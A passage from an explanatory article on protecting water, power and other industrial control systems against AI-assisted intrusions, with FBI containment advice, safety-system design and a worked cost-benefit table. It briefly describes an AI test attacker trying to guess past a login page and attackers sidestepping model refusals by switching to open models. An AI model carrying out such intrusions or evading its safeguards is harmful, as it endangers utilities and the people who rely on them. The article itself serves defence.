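Most operators need some connection between the two networks, and attackers can use it too, as the intruders in Ukraine did. In Monterrey, the AI failed to guess its way past the login page between them, but the page required only one password. Dragos expects defences that rely on prevention alone to become less effective as AI improves, and recommends secure remote access, stronger authentication and monitoring of traffic within the control network. Dragos sells such monitoring, but without it an operator may not notice an intruder who gets past the password until equipment such as a pump stops working.

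Detection is useful only if the response is fast enough. According to Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, the FBI hasn't said how often attackers with AI tools gain privileged access within three hours. But a security team that goes home at six and returns at eight the next morning would miss such an intrusion. The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected computers, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards.

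Automatic isolation can cause the disruption an attacker wants if it disconnects a controller that people depend on. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, the FBI decides in advance what may run automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. A water company could let software cut remote logins and the link to the office network, but leave the controllers running until an engineer decides whether to disconnect them. The tests with AI defenders showed that AI can also help with the response.

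### Safety systems and manual operation

An independent safety system can prevent damage even after an attacker has reached the ordinary controls. It has to be on a separate network, because intruders can otherwise reach the safety controllers too, as they did in the Triton attack. A mechanical device such as a float switch on a tank has no software for an AI to attack.

Even a safe shutdown is a partial success for an attacker who wanted to stop production. Shutting down a hospital's power supply or a town's heating may itself be dangerous, so operators also need a way to keep them running without the affected computers.

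Manual operation shortened the blackout in Ukraine but didn't prevent the overflow at Maroochy. It needs enough trained people near the equipment, and a company that has automated its sites and cut its staff may no longer have them.

### Measures that fail together

Insiders are dangerous partly because they can pass several defences at once. Suppose a site has three barriers, each of which independently stops 90% of attempts by outsiders. An outsider then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, while an insider who can walk past the first two barriers succeeds once in ten. If insiders take part in only 1% of attempts, they still account for about half of the successes. Adding a fourth barrier that insiders can also pass would not reduce the number of attacks in which they succeed.

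Technical measures can share a weakness too. If one account controls an employee's door card, remote login and payment approvals, an impostor who gets the help desk to reset that account's password gains control of all three.

Attackers can also switch to another method. In the earlier example where the attacker could try both an AI-made call and a bribe, a perfect callback rule would cut the chance of getting past stage A only from 58% to 30%, because the attacker could still try the bribe. Defenders would be wrong to conclude that the problem was solved just because no fake calls succeeded.

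Every check also takes honest people's time and sometimes reduces their trust. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing exercises caused stress and fatigue, although employees in other studies welcomed them. If a rule delays urgent work too often, staff will work around it, and an attacker can then use the same workaround. A few strict checks on dangerous actions are probably better than mild suspicion of everything.

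### Compared with safeguards in AI models

AI companies can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they can also ban suspicious accounts or restrict the strongest hacking abilities to approved users. Unlike a measure at a single site, one such change can protect thousands of potential victims, including small water companies that can't afford a good security team.

These safeguards usually act only on the step the model supplies. In the four-stage example, perfect safeguards would return the attacker's success rate to its earlier 0.3%, while a site's own defences can push it lower. Safeguards matter more against AI agents that run an entire intrusion, because a refusal then removes many digital steps at once.

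Model safeguards also don't apply to openly released models running on private computers. Suppose a safeguard stops 80% of attackers who use a protected model, but half of those it stops switch to an open model that works as well. The safeguard then prevents only 40% of the AI-assisted attempts. The benefit is larger if the open model is worse or takes skill to set up. Safeguards are therefore worth having, but a power station's operators can't assume an attacker will use a model that has them.

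### Choosing where to spend

A defender with limited money should look first for cheap measures that close several routes. The FBI similarly advises companies to start with software weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, because AI-driven attacks link small weaknesses together. CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* describes this as judging a weakness by the access it gives an attacker, not by its severity score alone.

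Suppose a tank overflow would cost a plant $10 million. Each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker causes one by deceiving staff, a 2% chance through a software flaw, and a 1% chance through a bribed employee who connects a device to the control network. The expected loss is about $500,000 a year. The callback rule stops half of the attacks that rely on deception, and training stops 12% of them (the relative reduction at UCSD Health). A better IT–OT boundary stops 75% of attacks that use deception or a software flaw, and a float switch stops 90% of attacks by any of the three routes. Everything in this example except the 12% is invented.

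| Measure | Cost per year | Loss prevented if bought alone | Loss prevented if the switch is already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rule | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Training | $30,000 | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| Better IT–OT boundary | $100,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Float switch | $20,000 | $450,000 | – |

The float switch is the best first purchase because every attack route ends at the tank. Once the switch is installed, the boundary no longer prevents enough of this particular loss to cover its cost, so the plant should recalculate after each purchase instead of following a fixed list. It should also count the other attacks each measure prevents. A float switch doesn't prevent data theft or payment fraud, while the callback rule might justify its cost by preventing fraudulent payments alone.

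The ranking doesn't depend much on the least certain figure. If the bribed employee could also disable the switch, the switch would prevent $360,000 instead of $450,000 but would still be the best first purchase. The bribe would then account for most of the remaining risk, so the next purchase might be a lock for the switch.
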